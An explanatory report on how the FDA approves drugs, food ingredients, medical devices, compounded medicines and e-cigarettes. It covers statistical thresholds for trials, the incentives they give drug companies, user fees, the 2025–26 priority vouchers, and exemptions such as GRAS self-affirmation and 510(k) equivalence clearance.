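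In November 2020 none of the FDA's outside advisers voted that Biogen had shown aducanumab to be effective. The agency extended its deadline by three months and in June 2021 granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure while it runs another trial. The measure in this case was the clearing of amyloid. Three advisers resigned. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives aducanumab as an extreme case of approval on weak statistical evidence. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then declined to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

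### What doctors may do with an approved drug

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, which the label describes along with the dose and the kind of patient. The law controls what companies market, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for anything else they think it might help, which is called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

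Thalidomide itself returned largely through off-label use. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, a rare disease in the United States, and tightly controlled its distribution. Most of the prescriptions went to cancer patients. The agency did not approve it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, until 2006, after doctors had been prescribing it for that disease for years. Off-label use spared those patients a long wait for a drug that turned out to help.

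Off-label use also weakens the rule. A company can seek approval for the use that is easiest to prove and earn most of its money from other uses. To prevent this, the law forbids companies to promote unapproved uses. Celgene, which sold thalidomide, paid $280 million in 2017 to settle claims that it had done so. The ban is under some legal pressure because a federal appeals court overturned a salesman's conviction in 2012 on the ground that the government could not punish truthful speech about an off-label use. Companies can avoid more of the process by selling products other than new drugs, since foods, medical devices and medicines that pharmacists mix to order face lighter rules.

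### Two kinds of mistake

Approving a drug that doesn't work exposes patients to side effects for no benefit and may keep them from a treatment that works, while refusing or delaying a good drug leaves them with the disease. For example, a Cato Institute article reports that from 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. High blood pressure is a leading cause of strokes, so some Americans probably died because they couldn't get these drugs, but nobody could identify those people.

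Officials get more blame for approving bad drugs than for failing to approve good ones, mainly because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and have doctors and lawyers. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. Officials who want to avoid criticism therefore have a reason to ask for another study.

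The imbalance shrinks when patients know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already begun to loosen its procedures for deadly diseases, and in 1992 it created the accelerated approval pathway that Biogen later used.

An article from FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that wrong refusals also do more lasting damage. Doctors and researchers keep learning about a drug after its approval, so they can discover and correct a wrong approval, but nobody keeps collecting evidence about a drug that is not on sale. A refusal also makes companies less willing to invest in the next drug. This is a fair point about the direction of the bias, though correction after approval can be slow. Doctors kept prescribing some ineffective pre-1962 drugs for decades.

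### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) was the first influential attempt to measure what the 1962 amendments cost. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without the law. The model predicted about 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), so the law seemed to have prevented about 25 a year. He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from what buyers would have been willing to pay for them, and checked the results against experts' ratings of drugs. By his estimate, the lost benefits greatly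 exceeded the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, and the net loss was equal to a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

Development had also become slower and more expensive. A Cato Institute paper reports that by 1976 developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

A 1977 Cato Institute essay described the policy community's treatment of this and similar studies as "exceedingly chilly", but there were also serious replies.

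Something other than the law may have reduced the number of new drugs. Chemists may already have used up the easy discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, and thalidomide had made companies everywhere more careful. The yield of drug research also fell in Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. It fell less steeply there, which suggests that the American law explains part of the decline but not all of it.

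Another reply is that willingness to pay is a good guide to the value of the lost drugs only if doctors and patients could tell whether drugs worked. The review that began in 1966 suggests that they often could not, since about a thousand products that it judged ineffective had sold for years. Patients also tend to recover, or to feel better for having taken a pill, whatever is in it. If buyers overvalued useless drugs, Peltzman's method would understate the benefit of removing them. His expert ratings partly answer this objection.

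It seems likely, then, that the 1962 law prevented a substantial number of useful drugs, but the size of the net loss is much less certain than the 5 to 10% figure makes it appear. More recent evidence is mostly about particular relaxations. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examined a 2017 loosening of the rules for generic drugs. It found that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, which more than made up for a weaker incentive to invent new drugs. It also found very large net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. That case was unusual because a deadly disease was spreading through the whole population, so delay was exceptionally harmful.

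### How strict the threshold should be

The usual statistical test for a trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* why this number should be the same for every disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) is a revised version of that paper.

Their method is to write down the expected harm from both kinds of mistake and from the trial itself, and then find the trial that makes the total smallest. If the harm to one patient from taking a useless drug with side effects counts as 1, the total is proportional to

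N·α + N·s·β + n·(1 + γ·N·s)

Here N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of refusing an effective one. The severity ratio s compares the harm of leaving the disease untreated with the harm of a useless drug. The trial has n patients in each half, and γ, set at 0.00004, measures how much each extra patient delays the drug. With 1,000 patients in each half, the delay does 4% as much harm as refusing an effective drug altogether.

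They used American data on deaths and disability to estimate the severity of each disease on a scale from 0 to 1, and put the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so a wrong refusal is about ten times as bad for each patient as a wrong approval. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, so a wrong refusal is slightly less bad than a wrong approval.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Best number of patients in each half of the trial |
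|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

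The comparison with 2.5% probably makes the FDA look more lenient than it is, because the agency has traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both only 0.0625% of the time. Even the threshold for prostate cancer is more lenient than that. However, the agency has often accepted a single trial for cancer drugs, so the stricter figure does not apply to every disease in the table.

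The analysis also assumes that half of the drugs entering these trials work. If that is true, and the FDA adopts the 27.9% threshold for pancreatic cancer with a trial that detects nearly all effective drugs, about 22% of the approved drugs will be useless, which a dying patient might well accept. If only one drug in ten works, about 72% will be useless, and patients would have great trouble finding the ones worth taking.

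Bates and colleagues object that the share of useless drugs depends on the threshold. A company weighs a drug's chances before deciding whether to run a trial, so a looser test gives it reason to try candidates it would otherwise have abandoned. The calculation treats the supply of drugs as fixed, so the threshold it gives for the deadliest diseases is probably too loose, at least where a successful drug would make a lot of money.

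### How a test deters useless drugs

A reviewer usually knows less about a drug than the company, which has seen the early results, chosen which ones to follow up and heard its own scientists' doubts. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) shows that a regulator can keep out companies that know their product is useless, even when it cannot identify them.

The argument needs only the company's expected profit. Suppose that a useless drug passes the test with probability a, that the trial costs C, and that approval is worth R to the company. The company pays C whatever happens and receives R only if the drug passes, so its expected gain from trying is

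aR − C

A company that knows its drug is useless will therefore run the trial only if aR exceeds C. To deter all such companies, the regulator must announce a test in which a is smaller than C/R, and then stick to it. Companies with good drugs still apply, because their chance of passing is much higher.

If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $500 million, a company breaks even when its drug has a 10% chance of passing. A test that passes 2.5% of useless drugs therefore easily deters companies with such drugs, since they would expect to lose $37.5 million (0.025 × $500 million − $50 million). A company whose drug works and has an 80% chance of passing expects to gain $350 million.

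If approval is worth $5 billion instead, the break-even chance falls to 1%. A company with a useless drug still has a 2.5% chance of passing the same test, so its expected gain is 0.025 × $5 billion − $50 million = $75 million. The company should now run the trial, even though neither the drug nor the test has changed. The table shows the expected gain under four rules, if the total cost stays at $50 million.

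| Rule | Chance that a useless drug passes | Approval worth $500 million | Approval worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both must succeed | 0.0625% | −$49.7 million | −$46.9 million |
| One trial with a strict threshold | 0.5% | −$47.5 million | −$25 million |
| One trial with the usual threshold | 2.5% | −$37.5 million | +$75 million |
| Two trials, one success is enough | 4.94% | −$25.3 million | +$197 million |

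If enough useless drugs are submitted, they can outnumber the effective ones among those approved. Bates and colleagues consider a test that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If there are 20 useless drugs for each effective one and all their owners apply, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless, compared with none if only the owners of effective drugs apply.

How close the FDA is to this danger depends on the assumed cost of a trial and value of approval. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, concluded that for an average phase 3 trial the regulator could approve about 15% of useless drugs and still deter their owners. This assumes that approval is worth six or seven times the cost of the trial. Bates and colleagues looked at cheap trials and very profitable drugs, which a company that wanted to gamble would choose. If a trial costs $50 million,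 requiring two successful trials fails to deter companies with useless drugs only when approval is worth more than $80 billion. The loosest rule in the table fails at about $1 billion, an ordinary value for an approved drug. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) fitted a similar model to three categories of drugs and found that the customary 5% threshold suits the median revenue in each, but we can infer little from this about the most profitable drugs.

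Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out other deterrents, including lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay, as Medicare did with aducanumab. Companies also rarely know for certain that a drug is useless, but the same calculation applies to drugs that are merely unlikely to work. A company that gives its drug a one in twenty chance of working, and faces the usual threshold, has about a 6.4% chance of passing. By this calculation, it should skip the trial if approval is worth $500 million and run it if approval is worth $5 billion.

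The deterrent also weakens if evidence becomes cheaper. If the $50 million trial cost $5 million, the owner of a useless drug that would be worth $500 million if approved would expect to gain $7.5 million under the usual threshold, instead of losing $37.5 million. A regulator would then have to tighten the test to deter the same companies.

Bates and colleagues suggest letting the reward grow with the evidence. The regulator would cap what a company may earn from a drug at the cost of the trial times a score, called an e-value, which is designed to average no more than 1 when the drug is useless. The owner of a useless drug could then not expect to earn more than the trial cost. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to trials in which the company watches the results come in and stops when it likes. For example, a company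 that had spent $50 million might get the right to earn up to $1 billion once its score reached 20. A useless drug has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, so its expected reward is at most $50 million. The FDA has no power to cap profits, so for now it can use only the threshold.

### User fees and the agency's reputation

By the late 1980s the FDA had a backlog of applications, and reviews often took more than two years. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted targets of six months to decide on drugs that promised a major improvement and twelve months for the rest. The law's renewal in 1997 cut the twelve months to ten. Review times roughly halved. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for about two-thirds of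 the agency's work on drug review.

The FDA relies on fees from the companies it regulates, which creates a risk of capture. The industry is more likely to gain influence through the terms of the fee law than through individual decisions, because the agency collects the same fee whether it approves or refuses a drug. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry, which wants faster reviews.

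Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, it is consistent with reviewers approving drugs they still have doubts about as a deadline nears.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power rests less on its legal authority than on its reputation for expertise and for protecting patients, which it built largely through the thalidomide affair. It has to keep that reputation with doctors, scientists, Congress, patients and drug companies, among others. Approving a dangerous drug badly damages that reputation, which makes the agency cautious. But an organised group of dying patients can damage it too, which helps explain why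 AIDS drugs moved faster than drugs for diseases without activists.

On this account, drug companies have mixed interests. They want quick approvals for themselves, but an approval is valuable partly because doctors trust the FDA to refuse bad drugs. The account fits the record better than simple capture by the industry does, since a captured agency is unlikely to have imposed the delays that Peltzman and others criticized. It also implies that anyone who can use the agency's reputation for some other purpose can do a lot of harm before the public notices.

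### Priority vouchers and the changes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot under which it would review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve one of five national priorities, which included meeting a public health crisis, making drugs more affordable and moving their manufacture to the United States. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that a company could not sell its voucher or use it for another drug, and a council from several disciplines took part in the review.

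The FDA granted its first approval under the voucher scheme on 9 December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity*. The drug was Augmentin XR, a long-acting antibiotic that the agency had first approved in 2002. By early 2026 the FDA had approved four products under the scheme, all within two months, and refused one, so a voucher did not guarantee approval. One of the four was a drug combination for multiple myeloma that had cut deaths by 54% in a phase 3 trial.

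Critics objected to the way the FDA chose drugs for the vouchers. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* quotes Kinnari Patel, who runs a think tank, as saying that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and his office really made the decision. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the agency that its political leadership had made approvals under the scheme "almost wholly and in an unprecedented manner". The evidence for this accusation from a political opponent is thin, since the FDA did not answer several of his inquiries. The secrecy is better documented. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that industry groups also asked for more openness, though their members stood to gain from the vouchers.

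The power to choose which drugs are reviewed first is valuable even if the standard for approval never changes. A drug that earns $1 billion a year gains roughly $750 million in early sales if its review is nine months shorter. An official can use faster review to reward a company for its prices, its factories or its politics without approving any drug that should have been rejected.

The FDA at first declined to review a Moderna flu vaccine that uses the same mRNA technology as the company's Covid vaccine, then reversed itself. According to BioSpace, President Trump had reportedly spoken to Makary between the two decisions. The reversal may have been right on the merits, but a company without access to the president would have had to rely on the ordinary appeals.

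Makary also wrote that the FDA would require one pivotal trial, the kind meant to settle whether a drug works, instead of the traditional two. The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* notes that the agency had long made exceptions, for example when a disease is so rare that patients are hard to find. It also reports that Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard, said the FDA was already the fastest drug regulator in the world and wondered what corners it would cut to review a drug in one or two months.

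The effect of dropping the second trial depends on how strict the standard is for the remaining one. At the usual threshold, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from one in 1,600 to one in 40, which is enough to make a gamble on a $5 billion drug worthwhile. But Bates and colleagues cite a study of drugs approved on a single pivotal trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding those for cancer and rare diseases. In every case, a useless drug would have had less than a 0.5% chance of producing so good a result. If reviewers keep to that standard, the gamble still loses money.

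The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers when Makary left in May 2026, and it has awarded none since. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the program. The agency also appeared to have stopped publishing its refusal letters, which it began doing in 2025 and which gave outsiders one of the few ways to compare the drugs it rejects with those it approves. The health department maintained that the voucher pilot was continuing.

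## Exemptions in approval laws: food ingredients, medical devices and compounded drugs

Congress wrote exemptions into the FDA's approval laws for many food ingredients, medical devices and medicines that pharmacists mix to order. New food ingredients and devices now usually reach the market through an exemption.

### Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 forbade companies to add a new substance to food until the FDA had approved it. The law exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. People originally understood the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, *From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). For a substance in use before 1958, long experience of eating it can be enough to show that it is safe. For anything newer, the experts'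 view must rest on the same quantity and quality of scientific evidence as an FDA approval would (Mondaq, *US Food And Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule*, 2026).

Formally, then, the exemption is no easier to meet than the approval standard for a new substance. But the law does not name anyone to decide whether the experts agree, and it does not expressly require a company to tell the FDA. Manufacturers have been free to decide for themselves that the experts agree since 1958, as HHS, the federal health department, acknowledges. Many used to ask the FDA to affirm their conclusions, which took up a lot of the agency's time. In 1997 the agency proposed a simpler system in which a company could send in its reasoning and the FDA would reply that it had no questions or that the reasoning was insufficient. The final version, in 2016, left this notice voluntary. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?*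 (2026) quotes the FDA as saying at the time that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require notice.

A company can therefore hire experts, get a favourable opinion and start selling, and the FDA may never hear of it. A company that does send a notice can ask the agency to stop its evaluation if the review goes badly, and some products have stayed on sale after such a request.

Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined the 451 notices that companies sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012 to see who had judged the substances safe. An employee of the manufacturer made the judgment in 22% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13%, and a panel picked by the manufacturer or the consulting firm in 64%. Companies chose to disclose these cases, so the judges in the undisclosed cases were probably no more independent.

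Nobody knows how many undisclosed cases there are. Reynolds and colleagues report that at least 1,000 substances had entered the food supply without notice to the FDA by 2011, compared with just over 1,200 voluntary notices by March 2025. In a 2022 analysis, the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, counted 766 new food chemicals since 2000. Companies had sought formal approval, which the 1958 law made the general rule, for only ten of them, or about 1%.

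Most of these substances may well be harmless, but the FDA usually learns about the harmful ones late. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish from the meal company Daily Harvest, and more than 130 of them went to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA did not announce until 2024 that tara flour failed to meet the GRAS standard and was an unapproved additive.

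Dietary supplements have an even wider exemption. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 classed vitamins, herbs and similar products as food, took their dietary ingredients out of the definition of a food additive, and left the FDA to prove that a product is unsafe. A company must notify the agency 75 days before selling an ingredient that was not on the market before October 1994. No notice is needed if the ingredient was already in the food supply in the same chemical form, so a company can introduce a substance into food as GRAS and then use it in supplements without notifying the FDA. Akin's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* notes that many supplements rely on GRAS substances. The FDA did not ban ephedra, a herbal stimulant used for weight loss, until 2004, after reports had linked it to more than 100 deaths.

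### The proposal to require notice

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies deciding for themselves that a substance is generally recognized as safe (GRAS), according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Proposed Self-GRAS Rule May Take Ingredients Off the Table*. This led to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a proposed rule published on 11 August 2026. It would require companies to submit a notice for every substance they consider GRAS, with seven exceptions.

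The proposal would not require approval, and it would be weaker than an ordinary notification rule. A company could sell a substance before sending the notice and throughout the FDA's review, which could last 360 days. DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026) points out that a company would not be breaking the law by selling a substance without sending a notice. The FDA would only consider the missing notice when choosing which substances to investigate.

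Companies whose substances are already on sale would have a year to send a short form with the substance's name, its uses and evidence that it was on the market, but no safety data. The FDA expects more than 1,000 substances could qualify, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to finish pending GRAS decisions before the rule takes effect so that they can use the short form. In the short run, the proposal therefore gives companies a reason to make more private GRAS decisions, although its purpose is to expose them. The consumer group CSPI (2026) welcomed the proposal but criticised it for lacking clear enforcement and for leaving a major gap in what the FDA knows about substances already in food.

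At the start of December 2026 the rule was still a proposal, with public comments due by 9 December. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply (National Law Review, *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). Even if the FDA finished the rule early in 2027, it could not require full notices until the second half of 2028. Opponents will probably sue before then and quote the agency's 2016 statement about its powers.

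The FDA accepts that only Congress could require approval, and it asked for that power in its 2027 budget request. Bills before Congress range from a notice requirement to FDA review of every GRAS substance. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and from January will control the committees that oversee the FDA, according to Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026). CSPI wants the agency to review every new food chemical before sale. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, which represents supplement makers, wants a public registry and would let companies keep deciding for themselves.

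New York's legislature passed a bill that would have made it unlawful to sell many GRAS substances without first filing a detailed report with the state. It would have been the first such state law, according to Keller and Heckman's *Governor Hochul Vetoes New York GRAS Disclosure Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State’s Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026), her reasons included the cost to the state and the FDA's proposal, which may never become law.

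### Medical devices and "substantial equivalence"

Congress extended prior approval to medical devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device goes into the highest class automatically, and its maker must obtain approval, usually with evidence from clinical trials.

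The law exempts a device from premarket approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Devices on sale in May 1976 could generally stay on the market, so without the exemption, makers of later rivals would have needed to run trials that their established competitors had never run. In the process, called 510(k) after the section of the law, the maker submits a comparison with an older device, the predicate, and the FDA clears the new device if it agrees that the two are substantially equivalent. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

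The predicate may itself be a device that the FDA cleared by comparison with an earlier one, and so on back to a device from before 1976 that nobody had to prove safe. Small differences can add up along such a chain. If an original implant fails within five years in 4% of cases, and each new version fails a tenth more often than the last, the tenth new version will fail in 10.4% of cases. Each increase would be too small to notice without a large trial.

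Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, are the best-known case. The FDA put them in its highest risk class, but because some had been on sale before 1976, it allowed new versions that were equivalent to existing devices. It didn't order manufacturers to submit full applications until 2016. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR XL hip in the United States in 2005 without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the chain of equivalence claims behind it through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades.

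The metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after British records showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR devices worldwide. DePuy also made a version for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the head of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. That version used much the same cup but needed full approval in the United States, and in 2009 the FDA refused it because of the clinical results. The ASR XL stayed on sale for another year because it had needed only clearance.

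A device can still serve as a predicate after its maker withdraws it voluntarily, but not after the FDA or a court forces it off the market. Boston Scientific withdrew its ProteGen sling, a treatment for incontinence, in 1999 because of complications, but the sling had already served as the predicate for a Johnson & Johnson mesh, which in turn became a predicate for other devices.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the process. In 2011 the institute concluded that clearance was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective, and could not do so as long as the test was equivalence to an older device. It did not claim that cleared devices were generally dangerous. It recommended that the FDA design a replacement, but the FDA kept the process.

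Few medical devices go through full approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at more than 50,000 devices that makers listed between 2003 and 2007. About 67% were exempt from any review before sale, 31% had gone through clearance and 1% had gone through full approval. The balance has not changed much since. In recent years the FDA has cleared roughly 3,000 devices a year and fully approved a few dozen new ones.

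Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved cleared devices, and 21 involved approved ones. Critics often cite the first number. There were about 30 times as many cleared devices as approved ones, however, so an approved device was several times more likely to have such a recall. Approval applies to the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, so this difference does not show that approval makes devices worse. The comparison also does not show how many of the 80 recalls full approval would have prevented. That would require similar devices to go through both tracks, as happened with DePuy's cup.

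### Pharmacy copies of weight-loss drugs

Compounding is the preparation of a medicine for a particular patient, for example a liquid for someone who cannot swallow a pill. Regulators inspect the pharmacies but do not review the medicines, so compounded drugs do not go through full drug approval. To stop pharmacies from becoming unlicensed drug manufacturers, the law generally forbids them to regularly copy drugs that patients can buy. Pharmacies may, however, copy a drug that the FDA lists as in shortage.

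Two kinds of pharmacy can make compounded drugs without FDA approval. State-licensed pharmacies fill prescriptions for individual patients. Larger outsourcing facilities, which register with the FDA and meet stricter manufacturing standards, may make batches without prescriptions. Congress created the second category in 2013, after contaminated injections from a Massachusetts pharmacy killed more than 60 people.

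In 2022 the FDA determined that Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly could not meet demand for their new weight-loss drugs, semaglutide (sold as Wegovy and Ozempic) and tirzepatide (Zepbound and Mounjaro). Pharmacies began making much cheaper versions, which attracted millions of patients, according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*. The exemption served its purpose, since many of these patients would otherwise have gone without the drugs. The FDA also received hundreds of reports of side effects, including some from patients who had measured the wrong dose, though such reports cannot show how often the copies caused harm.

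The FDA declared the last of the shortages over in February 2025. The outsourcing facilities largely stopped making copies, but many state-licensed pharmacies kept selling versions with a different dose or an added vitamin. An FDA policy allows a pharmacy to alter an approved drug if a prescriber decides that the change makes a "significant difference" for a particular patient.

In September 2026, after an inspection in November 2025, the FDA warned Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston, that it was copying the drugs in "inordinate amounts". Some of Empower's orders had no prescriber's statement that the change mattered, and others appeared to repeat the same reason word for word. CBS News describes the letter as the FDA's first move in the argument over where personalised medicine ends and mass production begins. Empower replied that it had already fixed many of the problems, and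 it denies Eli Lilly's claim in a separate lawsuit that its personalised products are a sham.

National Law Review's *Peptides* (2026) explains that compounders must also use an ingredient that meets an official quality standard, is part of an approved drug, or appears on an FDA list. Several peptides (short chains of amino acids) that people take for healing, fitness or long life meet none of these conditions. In July 2026 FDA staff advised against listing any of the seven peptides that an advisory committee was considering. Mondaq's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Several Peptides For Compounding For Various Uses* reports that the staff cited missing human trials and doubts about what the substances contained. The committee still backed six of them by narrow margins, such as eight votes to six for BPC-157.

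Adding a substance to the list can take years. On 28 October 2026 the health department announced that it did not intend to act against pharmacies that made the six peptides if they met certain conditions, including reporting serious side effects. Kennedy had supported wider access, but Lupkin (2026) reported in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* that the decision might not be enough to meet demand. The peptides remain unapproved and off the list, so pharmacies depend on a policy that a later health secretary could withdraw.

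### The case for exemptions

Without exemptions, the FDA would have to examine every minor change to every product. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court cited estimates that the agency spent about 1,200 hours on a full review of a device and about 20 on a clearance. At those rates, 3,000 clearances a year take 60,000 hours, or the work of about 33 people. Full reviews of the same devices would take 3.6 million hours, or the work of about 2,000 people. Makers would also have to pay for trials, and many would leave known flaws uncorrected because of the expense.

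The FDA long made a similar argument about food. According to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), the agency held that even compulsory notices would take too many resources, and that acting against unsafe substances after sale protected the public well enough. Its food programme has since lost staff, so the objection about resources still has some force.

This is a good argument for exempting small changes to products that the agency understands. It is much weaker for an artificial hip with a new bearing design or a food ingredient that few people have eaten. The FDA can also exempt whole types of simple device after considering each type once, as it has done for most types in the lowest-risk class. This saves nearly as much work as letting makers exempt themselves, but it works only for products similar enough to judge together.

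### Who decides that a product is exempt

| Exemption | Who decides that a product qualifies | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GRAS food substance | The company, with experts it chooses | The substance may go on sale, possibly without the FDA's knowledge |
| Device cleared by equivalence | The FDA, on the maker's application | The device stays off the market |
| Copy of a drug in shortage | The FDA, by listing the shortage | Copying stays unlawful |
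| Altered copy for one patient | The prescriber | The pharmacy may keep selling |

When a company can declare its own product exempt, the burden of proof moves back to the authority. The FDA has to discover that a substance is in food, obtain the evidence and show that experts do not generally consider it safe. The company can decide every doubtful case in its own favour, and it loses little by being wrong unless somebody checks. If the authority grants the exemption instead, the company has to tell it about the product first, so the authority at least has a record of what is on sale and who makes it.

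An exemption can be bad even when the authority grants it. The FDA cleared the ASR XL because the law required it to compare the implant with older ones instead of assessing whether it was safe. The decision on peptides shows that politicians can also grant an exemption against the advice of the agency's own scientists.

However, the authority can close an exemption it controls. When the FDA declared the shortages of weight-loss drugs over, the outsourcing facilities had no other legal basis for copying them and largely stopped. But state-licensed pharmacies could rely on prescribers' statements, and the FDA had to inspect Empower and read its prescriptions before it could object.

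## E-cigarettes: mass applications and unauthorised sales

The FDA also decides which new tobacco products Americans may buy, and since 2016 these have included e-cigarettes. Exemptions matter less here than for food or medical devices, but many unapproved products are still on sale. Companies applied to sell nearly 26 million products, far more than the agency could study, and importers sold many others without applying.

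### The 2009 Act and the 2016 rule

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 forbids the sale of a "new tobacco product" without an order from the FDA. A product is new if it came on the market after 15 February 2007 or if its maker has changed it since then. According to Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria, the FDA treats a product as new even if the change is too small to measure in the finished product. Cigarettes that were on sale in February 2007 and have not changed need no approval, so the most dangerous tobacco products stayed lawful.

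To get an order, a company must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that smokers will switch or quit against the chance that people who do not use tobacco will start. The agency must refuse if the company does not show this, and the Act gives it 180 days to decide.

At first the Act covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco, but it let the FDA add other products by rule. The agency added e-cigarettes in 2016. From 8 August that year, every e-cigarette on sale needed an authorisation, and none had one. The FDA promised not to enforce this requirement for two years while companies prepared their applications, and for another year while it reviewed them. In 2017 it moved the deadline for applying to 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as the review took.

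In those years Juul, a small device with flavoured pods, became popular with teenagers. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal court in Maryland struck down the 2017 extension. The court eventually set an application deadline of 9 September 2020 and let companies that met it keep selling for one more year.

### Applications by the million

Before the deadline, companies had listed more than 400 million products with the FDA, according to its *Perspective* (2021), and officials already doubted that they could review every application within a year. Companies applied for nearly 6.7 million products in time. One firm, which *Perspective* does not name, applied for more than 4 million in a single submission. In August 2021 the FDA refused to file one company's applications for about 4.5 million products, two-thirds of the total, because they lacked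 an adequate environmental assessment.

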